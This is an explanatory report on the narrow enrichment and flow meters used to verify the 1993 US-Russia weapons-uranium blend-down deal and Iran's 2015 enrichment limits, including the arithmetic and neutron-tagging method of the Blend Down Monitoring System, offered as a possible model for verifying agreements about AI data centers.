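# Meters that measure only what was agreed: uranium enrichment and flow monitors, and their use as a model for AI data centers

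## Uranium enrichment plants and the two agreements that put meters in them

Enrichment and flow monitors sit on the pipes of a uranium plant. They measure what share of the passing uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that matters for reactors and bombs, and some also measure how fast the uranium flows. Two political agreements provided for their ongoing use. In 1993, Russia agreed to let the United States use meters to monitor the dilution of uranium from Russian nuclear weapons into reactor fuel. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted meters from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world. Researchers looking for ways to check agreements on artificial intelligence have since taken an interest in these meters, because owners of AI data centers, like owners of uranium plants, do not want outsiders walking around inside.

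### How enrichment works

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. Less than 1 percent of it is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment increases the share of uranium-235. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, puts fuel for commercial reactors at 3 to 5 percent uranium-235 and weapons-grade material at over 90 percent. Uranium is formally classed as highly enriched (HEU) at 20 percent or more and as low enriched (LEU) below that.

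Enrichment plants separate uranium isotopes in a gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6). *Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Laughter, McCowan and colleagues, 2012) describes UF6 as a white crystalline solid at room temperature that turns to vapor at about 56°C. The plants separate it in gas centrifuges. American export rules, in NRC's *Appendix B to Part 110*, describe a centrifuge as a thin-walled cylinder, 75 to 650 millimeters across, that spins in a vacuum with its wall moving at about 300 meters per second or more. The spin presses the heavier molecules a little harder toward the wall, so gas drawn from nearer the axis is slightly richer in uranium-235.

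A single centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly and handles very little of it. Engineers therefore connect many centrifuges in a network called a cascade, side by side to carry more gas and one after another to raise the enrichment further. Gas enters the cascade as feed and leaves in two streams, the enriched product and the depleted tails. Header pipes, each serving many centrifuges, carry all three streams. A large plant has thousands of centrifuges and long runs of this piping between the cascades and the stations where workers fill and empty the cylinders.

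Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for bombs. Natural uranium has about 138 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 4 percent enrichment about 24 are left, and at 90 percent there is one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. So a plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has already removed most of the uranium-238 that a weapons maker would need to remove. *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin 2004) adds that centrifuge plants are modular and that cascades quickly reach steady operation, both of which make it easier to produce highly enriched uranium (HEU) without authorization at a supposedly civilian site. It also reports that Russian-designed plants may be especially easy to reconfigure. Russia made HEU at Novouralsk, Seversk and Zelenogorsk until the late 1980s and has used the same plants to make uranium for reactors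 since.

*Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, by Goldston, Walker and Glaser, estimates that, under its assumptions, a commercial plant could make 17 "significant quantities" of weapons-usable uranium a month if its operator reconfigured one-eighth of its capacity. A significant quantity is the IAEA's measure of roughly one bomb's worth. Inspectors at centrifuge plants therefore look for undeclared HEU, as well as for extra LEU made from undeclared feed and for declared material that has gone missing.

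### What the operator protects

An enrichment plant's most valuable secret is the design of its centrifuges. According to slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a centrifuge's separating power grows with its length and with the square of its wall speed. Wall speed depends on the rotor's radius and the number of turns per second (v = 2πrf), so a rotor 15 centimeters across with a wall speed of 300 meters per second turns about 640 times a second. A visitor who learned the rotor's length, diameter and spin frequency could therefore estimate its separating power. If he also counted the machines, he could work out the plant's capacity, and the way the pipes join the cascades would show him what enrichment the operator had set them up to produce.

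Efficient centrifuges are commercially valuable. Bukharin put the Russian cost of a separative work unit, the industry's measure of enrichment effort, at possibly 20 dollars, against about 70 in the United States. He attributed part of the difference to efficient centrifuges and part to cheap electricity, materials and labor. He estimated that enrichment exports earned Russia's atomic energy ministry about 728 million dollars in 2001. When Russia sold centrifuge plants to China in the 1990s, it shrouded certain sensitive equipment, though not the centrifuges themselves. Even so, one Russian participant told Bukharin that "we are doing this at our own peril; but the money is good."

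Governments have a further reason for secrecy, since the same centrifuge know-how could be used to build a small, hidden plant for making weapons material. The export guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members sell nuclear equipment, call for restraint in any transfer of enrichment technology. Inspectors are foreign nationals and could take what they learn in a cascade hall back to their own countries.

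Inspectors still enter cascade halls, under arrangements the two sides have worked out to limit what they see. For an unannounced inspection, the operator must open the hall within two hours of notice. Laughter and colleagues advise plant designers to lay out a fixed inspection route that hides sensitive machinery but leaves the necessary piping in view. They also suggest curtains or covers, and data displays that staff can switch off from a central point. The IAEA's protocol with Britain binds the agency to "take every precaution to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets" and to keep its activities to the minimum that effective inspection allows (UK government, 2024).

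These precautions work tolerably for visits, but they leave both sides with a problem. The inspector knows only what was in the pipe on the day of the visit. The operator has to trust that the curtains were in the right places, because an inspector who comes to check one pipe also sees the room it runs through. An instrument fixed to the pipe would solve both problems, provided it reported only on the pipe.

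### The 1993 HEU Purchase Agreement

The break-up of the Soviet Union left its weapons uranium in a country that could barely pay the people who guarded it. In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed that the United States buy the material as reactor fuel. The two governments signed an agreement to do so on 18 February 1993. The *Russian-U.S. agreement concerning the disposition of highly enriched uranium* covers about 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) from dismantled weapons, with an average uranium-235 content of 90 percent or more. Russia was to convert the HEU into low-enriched uranium (LEU) for commercial reactors, and a state-owned American company, the United States Enrichment Corporation, would buy the LEU over 20 years. Pavlov and Rybachenkov (2013), two former Russian officials, estimate in *The U.S.-Russian Uranium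 Deal* that the 500 tonnes would have been enough for 20,000 warheads.

Neff wanted the dilution done in Russia to employ as many Russian nuclear workers as possible. Pavlov and Rybachenkov report that Russia had its own reason to insist on this. The isotopic composition of the weapons uranium was classified, and shipping it to America undiluted would have revealed it. So from the start, the Americans could not freely study a sample of the material they most wanted to check.

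Plants at Seversk and Ozersk cut the metal weapon parts into chips, burned the chips to an oxide and purified it where necessary, and other workshops turned the oxide into UF6. Plants at Novouralsk, Zelenogorsk and Seversk then did the blending. All three are in closed cities, towns that the Soviet Union built for its weapons program and to which the Russian state still restricted access. The HEU gas and a stream of much less enriched UF6, the blendstock, met at a T-shaped pipe junction called a blending tee and left as a single stream of LEU.

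According to Bukharin, a full year's blending combined 30 tonnes of HEU at 93 percent with about 917 tonnes of blendstock at 1.5 percent to make about 947 tonnes of LEU at 4.4 percent. Natural uranium, at 0.7 percent, could also have brought the HEU down to 4.4 percent. But the HEU contained too much of another isotope, uranium-234, along with other contaminants, and natural uranium would have diluted them less. By simple mass balance, each tonne of HEU would have needed only about 24 tonnes of natural uranium, instead of about 31 tonnes of the 1.5 percent blendstock. Russian engineers therefore took depleted uranium, which has little uranium-234, and enriched it to 1.5 percent. This took a great deal of centrifuge work.

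The February 1993 agreement did not specify how the United States would confirm that all this had happened. It required only that the parties establish "transparency measures" in a separate accord before the first contract. The parties chose the word "transparency" deliberately. *HEU Transparency Program*, a paper from Argonne National Laboratory, describes an agreement "crafted to avoid the rigid verification procedures" of earlier arms control treaties, and defines transparency as agreed measures meant to build confidence that the parties are meeting its objectives. Roughly, under verification the inspecting side asks for whatever access it needs to find out what it must know, whereas under transparency it gets only the access on a list that both sides have signed.

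According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Implementing HEU Transparency Measures*, the Americans feared that Russia would sell them LEU freshly made in its centrifuges and keep the weapons uranium. The Russians wanted to know that nobody in America would enrich the purchased LEU back up to weapons grade, so they received monitoring rights of their own at the American enrichment plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, where the cylinders arrived, and at five factories that made the fuel.

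US officials had no access to the sites where Russia took its warheads apart, and GAO notes that a March 1994 protocol let them monitor only the concentration of uranium-235 in the uranium being processed. American monitors first visited a Russian plant in February 1996. They could watch some of the chemical steps, check seals and read accounting papers, and in doing so they saw some sensitive commercial information but nothing classified.

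In October of that year Russia agreed to further measures, including American equipment at the blending points that would continuously measure both flow and enrichment. This equipment, the Blend Down Monitoring System, was installed at Novouralsk in early 1999 and later at the other two blending plants. According to Sandia National Laboratories, which designed its tamper-indicating enclosures, the system supplied information even when no American was on site. Russia finished diluting the 500 tonnes in 2013. The blending had produced about 15,000 tonnes of LEU, which for years provided the fuel for around a tenth of American electricity.

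### The 2015 Iran deal

In Iran's case, the worry was instead that the uranium at Natanz, the country's main enrichment plant, which no one doubted was low enriched, might be enriched further. On 14 July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. According to TASS's *Iran agrees not to enrich uranium more than 3.67% within 15 years* (2015), Iran agreed to enrich uranium only at Natanz for 15 years, and during that time to no more than 3.67 percent, which is within the range of power-reactor fuel.

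As the atom count above suggests, a ceiling on enrichment would not have been enough by itself. At 3.67 percent, only about 26 atoms of uranium-238 remain for each atom of uranium-235, and a state with many centrifuges and a large stock of such material is not far from a weapon. The deal therefore also limited the number of centrifuges and the size of the stockpile. Natanz had held over 16,000 centrifuges, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, and Iran agreed to enrich with 5,060 of the oldest type for ten years. Middle East Eye's *The Iran nuclear agreement in a nutshell* gives the stockpile limit as 300 kilograms of UF6 for 15 years.

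The IAEA was responsible for checking Iran's compliance. Iran already had a safeguards agreement with the agency, like almost every state that has renounced nuclear weapons, and under the deal it also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, a standard supplement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The deal also added measures that existed only in it. *Inspections and Monitoring*, a chapter from a guide to the deal by Harvard's Belfer Center, lists daily access to the relevant buildings at Natanz for 15 years, and modern equipment, including electronic seals and instruments that measure enrichment continuously, for 15 years "or longer". To measure enrichment continuously, the IAEA installed its online enrichment monitor on header pipes. The monitor's readings could go electronically to inspectors at the site but not directly to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. The deal broke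 down long before its 15-year terms ended.

### Narrow meters, and two meanings of "nonintrusive"

Each agreement had a host, the state whose plant was monitored, and a monitoring party, which received the readings. In Russia the monitoring party was the government of a former enemy, the United States, and in Iran it was an international agency, the IAEA. Both used a narrow meter, an instrument built to report only the quantities the parties have agreed on. A gauge on a blending tee that reports enrichment and flow is a narrow meter, but a camera in the same room is not, even if few people look at its pictures, because it records more than those quantities.

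Engineers often call such instruments nonintrusive, as Bukharin calls the American monitors, but the word has two easily confused meanings. An instrument is physically nonintrusive if it works from outside the pipe, without anyone cutting the metal, drawing off gas or interrupting the process. In terms of secrecy, it is nonintrusive if it discloses no more than the parties agreed to.

How physically intrusive an inspection is and how much it reveals can vary independently. Before the continuous monitoring equipment arrived, American monitors at Novouralsk could ask Russian technicians, up to four times a year, to draw gas samples at the blending point. The technicians had taken 11 samples by October 1998 and analyzed them while the Americans watched. This was physically intrusive because someone had to remove uranium from the process, yet the Americans learned little beyond enrichment levels.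 An inspector who walks through a cascade hall touches nothing but may learn a great deal.

The second sense is harder to guarantee. A host can see that a detector is clamped to the outside of a pipe, but it is harder to see what the detector picks up. The radiation from uranium depends on more than its uranium-235 content, which mattered to a government that classified the rest of the uranium's composition. How narrowly a meter measures depends on its electronics and the rules for handling its data as much as on its location.

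Russia and Iran both accepted the meters, but the meters' narrow scope may not be what persuaded them. Russia agreed to the continuous monitors in a package that came with an advance payment of 100 million dollars, and Iran got relief from sanctions. Either government might have accepted a broader instrument on the same terms, or refused a narrow one without them. It is also unclear whether a promise to measure only what was agreed would be enough to persuade the owner of an AI data center to accept a meter, since such owners guard their models and their customers' data at least as closely as an enrichment company guards its centrifuges.

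## Choosing what to measure and where to put the meter

A meter cannot directly measure whether a country is keeping a promise to destroy weapons uranium. Negotiators and engineers therefore had to find a property of the gas that would change if the host country broke its promise, and a section of pipe where a meter could detect the change. Russia and Iran had made different promises, so the meters went on different kinds of pipe and did not all measure the same quantities.

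### What Russia had promised

In the *Agreement Concerning the Disposition of Highly Enriched Uranium Extracted from Nuclear Weapons* and its 1994 protocol, Russia promised to take the HEU out of nuclear weapons, put that same HEU through an oxidation plant, and blend the declared quantity of it down to LEU. A pipe meter could help verify the blending but not the uranium's origin, since the uranium-235 content of the gas is the same whether or not the metal came out of a warhead.

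*Blend Down Monitoring System Fissile Mass Flow Monitor* (Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues, 2005), an account by Oak Ridge engineers of the equipment at Seversk, describes mixing HEU of about 90 percent with blendstock of about 1.5 percent to make product of about 4 percent. Measuring enrichment on the product pipe alone would not have shown that the product came from HEU, because Russia could also make 4 percent uranium by running natural uranium through its centrifuges. The Americans feared this substitution, so they also had to measure the HEU upstream, before it was blended.

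It is not entirely clear how much the Americans were entitled to measure there. GAO read the 1994 protocol as limiting them to uranium-235 concentration, but the protocol's wording is looser, calling uranium-235 content "among the major parameters" of monitoring for both sides. In practice, the Americans began with concentration measurements and a good deal of Russian paperwork.

Measuring enrichment alone was not enough, because Russia had promised to blend a declared quantity of HEU. Three enrichment readings at the tee show the proportions in which the streams are mixing, but the readings would be the same whether the tee handled 30 kilograms of HEU a day or 30 grams.

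The October 1996 package therefore added flow to the list, and a December 1996 annex for the Novouralsk plant provided for American instruments on each of the three pipes. Until those arrived, the monitors had to use the plant's own flow gauges. These were orifice plates, metal plates with a hole that narrows the pipe. The gas pressure drops across the plate by an amount that depends on the flow. Russian staff measured the hole and mounted the plate while Americans watched, and the Americans could then check the seals and read the pressure on either side.

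### The arithmetic of the tee

The proportions follow from the enrichments. Each kilogram of 90 percent uranium is 86 percentage points above the 4 percent target, and each kilogram of 1.5 percent blendstock is 2.5 points below it. The two cancel when there are 86 / 2.5 = 34.4 kilograms of blendstock for every kilogram of HEU, which gives 35.4 kilograms of product. (Bukharin's ratio is lower, about 31 to 1, because his product is richer.)

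The flow monitor reports fissile mass flow, the grams of uranium-235 that pass each second, so uranium-235 is the quantity to add up. The kilogram of HEU contains 0.90 kilograms of uranium-235, the blendstock 0.52, and the product 1.42. Although the blendstock pipe carries more than 34 times as much uranium as the HEU pipe, it carries only a little more than half as much uranium-235.

The ranges Oak Ridge specified for the Seversk instrument fit these proportions closely. The two middle columns of the table show what should be in the other pipes, calculated from the lowest and highest HEU flows in the specification.

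| Pipe | Uranium-235 per kg of HEU (kg) | Expected flow, low end (g/s) | Expected flow, high end (g/s) | Specified range, Uckan and colleagues (g/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEU | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.27–0.54 |
| Blendstock | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.12–0.30 |
| Product | 1.42 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.40–0.90 |

If a tee ran all year, the HEU range would correspond to between 9.5 and 19 tonnes, which is about right for one of three plants sharing 30 tonnes a year. According to GAO, Novouralsk's share for 1999 was 12 tonnes.

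A pipe junction neither adds nor removes uranium, so the fissile (uranium-235) flows in the two incoming pipes must add up to the fissile flow in the outgoing one. The total uranium flows, each calculated by dividing fissile flow by enrichment, must add up too. The six readings at a tee (enrichment and fissile flow in each of three pipes) can therefore be checked against each other in two ways.

If the operator drew off a third of the HEU between the HEU meter and the tee, uranium-235 in the product would fall from 1.42 to 1.12, a drop of 21 percent, and the product's enrichment would fall from 4 to about 3.2 percent. To hide the theft from the product meter, he would have to restore 4 percent at the same output by using richer blendstock, at about 2.35 percent instead of 1.5. The blendstock meter would then show a uranium-235 flow nearly 60 percent higher than it should be.

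The accuracy of the instruments limits these checks, however, and the flow specification allowed a wide error. Uckan and colleagues give an uncertainty of plus or minus 25 percent for fissile mass flow at Seversk, and GAO, writing earlier about the same family of equipment, gives 20 percent. A 21 percent shortfall in the product could fall within the 25 percent margin, so the enrichment monitor would have to detect it. That is one reason to measure both flow and enrichment, even though in theory inspectors could learn a good deal about the blending from either set of three readings.

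### Why the tee, and what it took to use it

The tee suited both sides. All the HEU that Russia meant to count toward the deal had to pass through it or its counterparts at the other two plants, and it was the last place where the HEU and the blendstock were still separate. The tee was inside an enrichment plant but contained no centrifuges, so a meter there could show the mixing without measuring how the plant enriched uranium.

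Flow readings at the tee also gave away less sensitive information than they would have elsewhere. The American buyer and Russian seller had already agreed on the tonnage to be delivered each year, so the readings mostly confirmed a figure the Americans had. In an ordinary enrichment plant, flow readings would have revealed how much the plant produced.

A second annex of December 1996 gave Russia a matching right to install flow and enrichment instruments at Portsmouth if Russian uranium ever went into the enrichment cascade there. The instruments were to go on the outside of the feed pipes. The Americans said they had no plans to feed the uranium into the cascade, apart from small amounts left over from sampling and similar handling.

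The meters at Seversk needed their own room. The flow monitor irradiates the gas with neutrons at one point and detects the resulting radiation further along the pipe, so it needs heavy shielding and some length of pipe. The flow monitor's assemblies and the main cabinet weighed about four tonnes in total, according to the weights that Uckan and colleagues list. The engineers also had to space the equipment so that radiation from the source on one pipe did not swamp the detectors on another.

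Pipe size was also a problem. Oak Ridge had designed the earlier monitors, at Novouralsk and Zelenogorsk, for pipes about 10 centimeters across. In the blendstock and product pipes, the gas contained so little uranium-235 that the signal was weak and readings took a long time. Stronger neutron sources would have helped, but the plant limited radiation to 2 millirem an hour at one meter from the equipment. So the plant rebuilt its piping in the monitoring room, using pipes 20 centimeters wide for those two streams, which hold about four times as much gas per meter at the same pressure. The measurement is nonintrusive once the meter is running, as Uckan and colleagues describe it, but the plant had to change its pipework first.

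### The centrifuge hall and the Hexapartite project

Governments had disagreed for years over a more sensitive location, the centrifuge hall. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disputes, particularly over inspectors' access to sensitive areas, held up a model safeguards approach for enrichment plants for more than a decade. In November 1980, six countries with centrifuge technology, including the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, joined the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project.

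In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, a surviving American contribution, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instrument, location and procedure for a centrifuge plant then planned for Portsmouth. They judged 84 practicable and narrowed these to ten candidate strategies. They wanted inspection of the process buildings to confirm that no HEU could be present, that the declared flows and stocks of LEU were complete, and that the plant's layout and operation matched what the operator had reported.

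They judged that a gamma-ray monitor fixed to a cascade pipe was useful only for detecting highly enriched uranium, and that checking the layout required a person to see it. An instrument and a visual inspection together might meet all three aims, but they cautioned that a small group had made these judgments, in some cases on very limited experimental evidence.

Gordon and colleagues also looked for ways to keep inspectors out of the hall. Plant staff could install a sealed instrument and swap its modules while the inspectorate checked its signals from elsewhere on the site. Staff could also carry sealed portable detectors from pipe to pipe while the inspector waited outside. Inspectors would then have needed a reliable way to tell from a distance where the detector was and whether staff were using it properly. Gordon and colleagues thought the portable detectors were the most technologically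 difficult of their options and possibly impracticable.

The negotiations were hard even among allies. Walker writes that by late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch government would make its own arrangement with the inspectors for the plant at Almelo. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* reports that the project finally concluded that giving inspectors "limited-frequency unannounced access" to cascade areas was the best solution for commercial plants in countries that had renounced nuclear weapons. Boyer's *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (2014) puts the frequency at 4 to 12 visits a year for plants below a certain size.

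*Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* explains that inspectors inside the hall were to check the product gas with a go/no-go test, which gives a pass or a fail instead of an exact enrichment. The project had therefore already settled on a narrow measurement, but a person still had to carry the instrument in.

American monitors in Russia had no comparable right to inspect cascades under the purchase agreement, and they largely did not need one for the agreement's purposes. Russia had promised to put particular material through a particular process, and a meter on that process could confirm that it did. The Hexapartite countries were checking that no HEU was being made anywhere in a plant. A single meter cannot establish that, because an operator making HEU would withdraw it somewhere else.

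Bukharin (2002), in *U.S.-Russian Bilateral Transparency Regime to Verify Nonproduction of HEU*, faced the same difficulty in designing a scheme to confirm that neither country was making new HEU. The scheme centered on a continuous enrichment monitor on the product pipe, but he also wanted unannounced visits to the cascade halls to look for extra pipes and unusual valves. The monitor would sit near the point where the plant collects its product, outside the area covered by those visits, and its readout to inspectors could be limited to whether the product was HEU or LEU. He advised against flow checks because he thought Russia might refuse them, since they would reveal the plant's output.

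### Iran's ceiling and the header pipe

Iran's 3.67 percent limit was also a promise not to do something, but checking it required measuring only the enrichment of the product gas. Flow did not matter for this check because the limit was the same however fast Natanz worked. The separate limit on the stockpile did depend on quantity, but inspectors can check a stockpile by weighing cylinders, which Boyer says they can do to within about 1 to 5 kilograms.

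The difficulty was precision. Inspectors looking for HEU in a plant that makes reactor fuel need only distinguish enrichment of 20 percent or more from about 4 percent, so a crude instrument will do. At Natanz, the product was at 3.49 percent in Boyer's 2014 figures, and the ceiling is only about 5 percent higher in relative terms. A meter as rough as the Russian flow specification could not have distinguished a plant within the limit from one slightly over it.

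Centrifuge plants have a natural place for such a meter, as the Portsmouth design described by Gordon and colleagues shows, though Natanz is a different plant. In each process building, the centrifuges and their service pipes crowded the floor. Overhead pipes ran from the ends of the cascades across a small aisle to header pipes along the wall of a lower bay, which held pumps, electrical gear and ventilation equipment. Each building had eight groups of six cascades, and their headers connected to larger headers at one corner. Someone could have fitted a meter there to cover the output of all 48 cascades without standing among the centrifuges.

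Moving the meter downstream has a drawback, because the header mixes gas from all the cascades. If one of 48 equal cascades made uranium at 6 percent and the other 47 made it at 3.5, the header would carry gas at 3.55 percent, still under Iran's ceiling. Mixing alone would gain the operator nothing, since the cylinders would also fill with 3.55 percent uranium. The danger is that the operator could divert gas before it reaches the header, which a header meter would not detect. Meters on every cascade would reduce that danger, but there would be many more to install and maintain, and they would bring technicians closer to the machines.

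### Samples, portable detectors or a permanent meter

The Americans in Russia could also rely on laboratory samples, as they did at Novouralsk for nearly three years. Samples were by far the most accurate option. The annex required the laboratory to measure uranium-235 to within 0.5 percent of the value. It also set out a procedure to stop the technicians from giving a sample special treatment. The staff drew one sample each of HEU, blendstock and product, and the Americans watched them seal the containers. For the HEU measurement, the staff placed the sample with two containers of reference uranium enriched to 90 percent and covered all the identification numbers. The Americans shuffled the three containers before handing them over, and both sides uncovered the numbers only after the analysis. They used a similar routine for the other two samples.

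This let the monitors use the host's laboratory without having to trust it entirely. They could also request samples as late as 8 a.m. on the day of sampling, but they obtained only 11 sets, about one every three months. GAO reports that the United States paid the plant $124,391 for the 11 analyses, or about $11,000 each. All of them showed weapons-grade uranium going into the blend.

Portable detectors worked best earlier in the process. American monitors were not certified to work in Russian plants, so Russian technicians operated the American-made detectors and recorded the results while the monitors watched. Gordon and colleagues had doubted a similar idea in 1981, but here the inspector was in the room and could see where the detector was pointing. The monitors chose which containers to test. Because the detectors work through the container wall, they could confirm that a sealed box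 held HEU without revealing the shape of the weapon part inside, which Russia classified.

Portable detectors were less convincing on process pipes. Bukharin reports that European inspectors had trouble with odd pipe sizes, gas pressure and uranium deposits on the pipe walls, and that only one of the plants run by Urenco, the British-Dutch-German enrichment company, used the technique routinely. Russian pipes might also still carry traces of HEU from past production, which could cause a detector to falsely indicate a new violation.

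Both methods also required someone to be on site. At Novouralsk the Americans had a permanent office and could visit the blending area daily. At the other plants they had to give 30 working days' notice and could make at most six visits a year of up to five days each, so they were absent at least 335 days a year.

Such gaps between visits can matter a great deal at a centrifuge plant. Boyer estimated in 2014 that Natanz, with about 8,900 centrifuges and a stock of low-enriched uranium, would need about 117 days to make enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The first step, enriching from 3.5 to about 19 percent, would take all but 13 of those days. Monthly visits have a fair chance of catching a plant that goes through the whole sequence, but a plant that already held 19 percent uranium could finish between two visits.

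The continuous meter kept recording through such gaps. For Russia, it also meant fewer visits. Under the 1996 annex, the Americans lost the right to request samples at Novouralsk once installation of the meters began. After the meters were in place, the annex allowed monitors to visit the blending point every two weeks for the first four months, then only every two months.

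## How the blend-down monitor measured flow and enrichment

The Blend Down Monitoring System (BDMS), which kept recording between American visits, combined two instruments. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built the flow monitor, and Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico built the enrichment monitor. Each of the three pipes at a blending tee carried both. The monitors worked from outside the pipe and did not rely on the plant's own gauges.

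Measuring the flow was difficult because UF6 moving steadily through a pipe looks the same from outside as UF6 standing still. Each stretch of gas is identical to the one before it. To time the gas, the engineers had to mark it without putting anything into the pipe.

### Marking the gas with neutrons

The monitor marked the gas by splitting a few of its uranium atoms. The neutrons came from californium-252, an artificial isotope that emits them as it decays. At Seversk, according to Uckan and colleagues, four sources of 3 micrograms each were spaced evenly around the pipe and together emitted about 26 million neutrons a second. Californium-252 has a half-life of about 2.65 years, so after two years the sources had about 59 percent of their original strength. The engineers planned to replace them about every two years.

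Neutrons leave the californium too fast to split much uranium-235. Polyethylene blocks around the sources slowed the neutrons, which lose energy when they bounce off the hydrogen in the plastic. Slow neutrons readily split uranium-235 but almost never uranium-238, so the number of fissions in the gas depended on how much uranium-235 was passing.

A shutter sat between the polyethylene and the pipe. It was an aluminum cylinder lined with lithium and epoxy, with a gap in the lining. A motor slid the cylinder back and forth along the pipe, so that neutrons passed through the gap to the gas for 10 seconds, and then the lining absorbed them for 10 seconds. The gas left the source in alternating stretches, one with fresh fission products and one with almost none. When the gas moved at 0.1 meters per second, each stretch was a meter long.

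When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it leaves two fragments that go on emitting gamma rays for anything from seconds to hours. The flow monitor detected these delayed gamma rays further down the pipe. Uckan, March-Leuba and colleagues (1999), in *Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation for Transparency in HEU Blenddown*, an account of the first installation at Novouralsk, fitted the emission after a fission with a sum of five decaying terms:

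n(t) = Σ αᵢ e^(−λᵢt)

Here n(t) is the number of gamma rays per second t seconds after the fission, and each term has its own starting strength α and decay rate λ. With the constants in the paper, a fission yields about 0.43 gamma rays a second at first, about 0.10 after 6 seconds and about 0.001 after ten minutes. Fission fragments also emit delayed neutrons, which could have been used to follow the gas. March-Leuba, Powell and colleagues (1999) explain in *The Blend Down Monitoring System Demonstration at the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant* that the monitor uses gamma rays because each fission produces about 400 times as many of them as delayed neutrons.

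Many of the fragments never made it downstream. The gas at the tee was thin, at around 44 to 55 Torr, or 6 to 7 percent of atmospheric pressure. By the range formulas in the 1999 paper, a fragment at 44 Torr travels some 6 to 8 centimeters before the gas stops it. In a pipe 10 centimeters across, most fragments hit the wall first and stay there. By the paper's formula, about a third survive. The software had to correct the downstream count for this loss to avoid greatly underestimating the amount of uranium.

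### From a delay and a pulse to grams per second

The downstream detectors were crystals of bismuth germanium oxide that surrounded the pipe and flashed when gamma rays struck them. The electronics counted the flashes every tenth of a second, excluding any from gamma rays below 300 kiloelectronvolts (keV). This cutoff removed the 186 keV gamma rays that uranium-235 emits even without neutrons.

Two things about the resulting signal mattered. One was the delay between the opening of the shutter and the rise in the count. If the detector is 3 meters from the source and the rise comes 6 seconds late, the gas is moving at 0.5 meters per second. The other was the size of the rise, which is proportional to the grams of uranium-235 in each meter of pipe. Multiplying the two gives the fissile mass flow:

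grams per second = meters per second × grams of uranium-235 per meter

The HEU pipe at Seversk, for example, ran at 44 Torr. At that pressure and about 300 kelvin (27°C), the ideal gas law gives 2.35 moles of UF6 per cubic meter. One meter of pipe 10 centimeters wide has a volume of 0.00785 cubic meters, so it holds about 0.0185 moles of UF6, which contain 4.35 grams of uranium. At 90 percent enrichment, 3.9 grams of that is uranium-235. If the gas moves at 0.1 meters per second, 0.39 grams of uranium-235 pass each second, or about 34 kilograms a day.

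This sits comfortably inside the range of 0.27 to 0.54 grams per second for which Oak Ridge specified the instrument. The specified speeds, 0.06 to 0.12 meters per second, imply 4.5 grams per meter, which is what the gas law gives at about 50 Torr, the bottom of the recommended pressure range. (The 1999 paper uses 7 grams per meter at roughly 52 Torr in one of its sample calculations. The gas law gives about 4.7, so that figure looks too high.)

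In practice the pulse was buried in other counts, and the software had to dig it out. The 1999 paper sets out how:

1. The software collected counts in blocks of 60 seconds, each covering three shutter cycles, and added every new block to a running average. It kept one average with a short memory and one with a long memory, so that together they could follow a change in the flow and also settle on a precise value. Each contained several hours of data.
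2. It compared the averaged counts with a library of pulse shapes that the engineers had computed beforehand, one for each possible gas speed.
3. For each trial speed u, it found the uranium-235 concentration C and the background levels that fitted the counts best, and it kept the speed with the smallest remaining error.
4. It multiplied that speed by the matching concentration, and repeated the whole calculation every minute.

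The error it minimized was

ε(u) = ∫ W(t) [M(t) − (B + B_s(t) + C(u) N(t,u))]² dt

where M(t) is the averaged count, N(t,u) is the computed pulse for speed u, and B is the steady background in the room. W(t) is a weight equal to 1 while the shutter is still and 0 while it is moving, so that the counts taken during the half second or so of movement drop out.

The remaining term, B_s(t), is a background that rises and falls with the shutter. Moving the shutter changed how many neutrons the polyethylene and the pipe absorbed, and absorbed neutrons produce gamma rays. Some of these reached the detectors immediately. The effect could be as much as 25 percent of the total background if the detector was close to the source. Longer counting reduces random noise but not this background, which repeats in every cycle. The software could separate it from the gas signal only because the gas signal arrived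 later. One computer therefore moved the shutters on all three pipes in step, and the engineers chose the distance from source to detector so that the delay would suit the shutter's cycle.

The shape of the pulse also depended on the kind of flow. The HEU moved in a slow, smooth (laminar) flow, in which gas at the center of the pipe travels faster than gas near the wall, so the pulse spread out. In the other two pipes, the gas moved several times faster and was turbulent, which kept the marked stretches more compact. The library held separate sets of pulse shapes for laminar and turbulent flow.

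According to the engineers, uranium deposits inside the pipe did not disturb the measurement. A deposit stays in place, so it adds to the steady background and produces no delayed pulse.

Once a minute, the software also tested whether the counts fitted a moving stream of uranium-235 better than no uranium-235. It reported the result as a confidence level, which the monitors could use to judge how far to trust the accompanying flow figure.

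The monitor measured speed more reliably than concentration. It calculated speed from a length of pipe and a travel time, with a specified uncertainty of 5 percent. The concentration depended on a chain of estimates: how many neutrons reached the gas, how many fragments survived, and what share of the gamma rays the detectors caught. Engineers calculated these by computer simulation and then checked them in tests. Errors in the estimates carried over to the fissile mass flow and probably explain most of its 25 percent uncertainty.

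### Following the HEU through the tee

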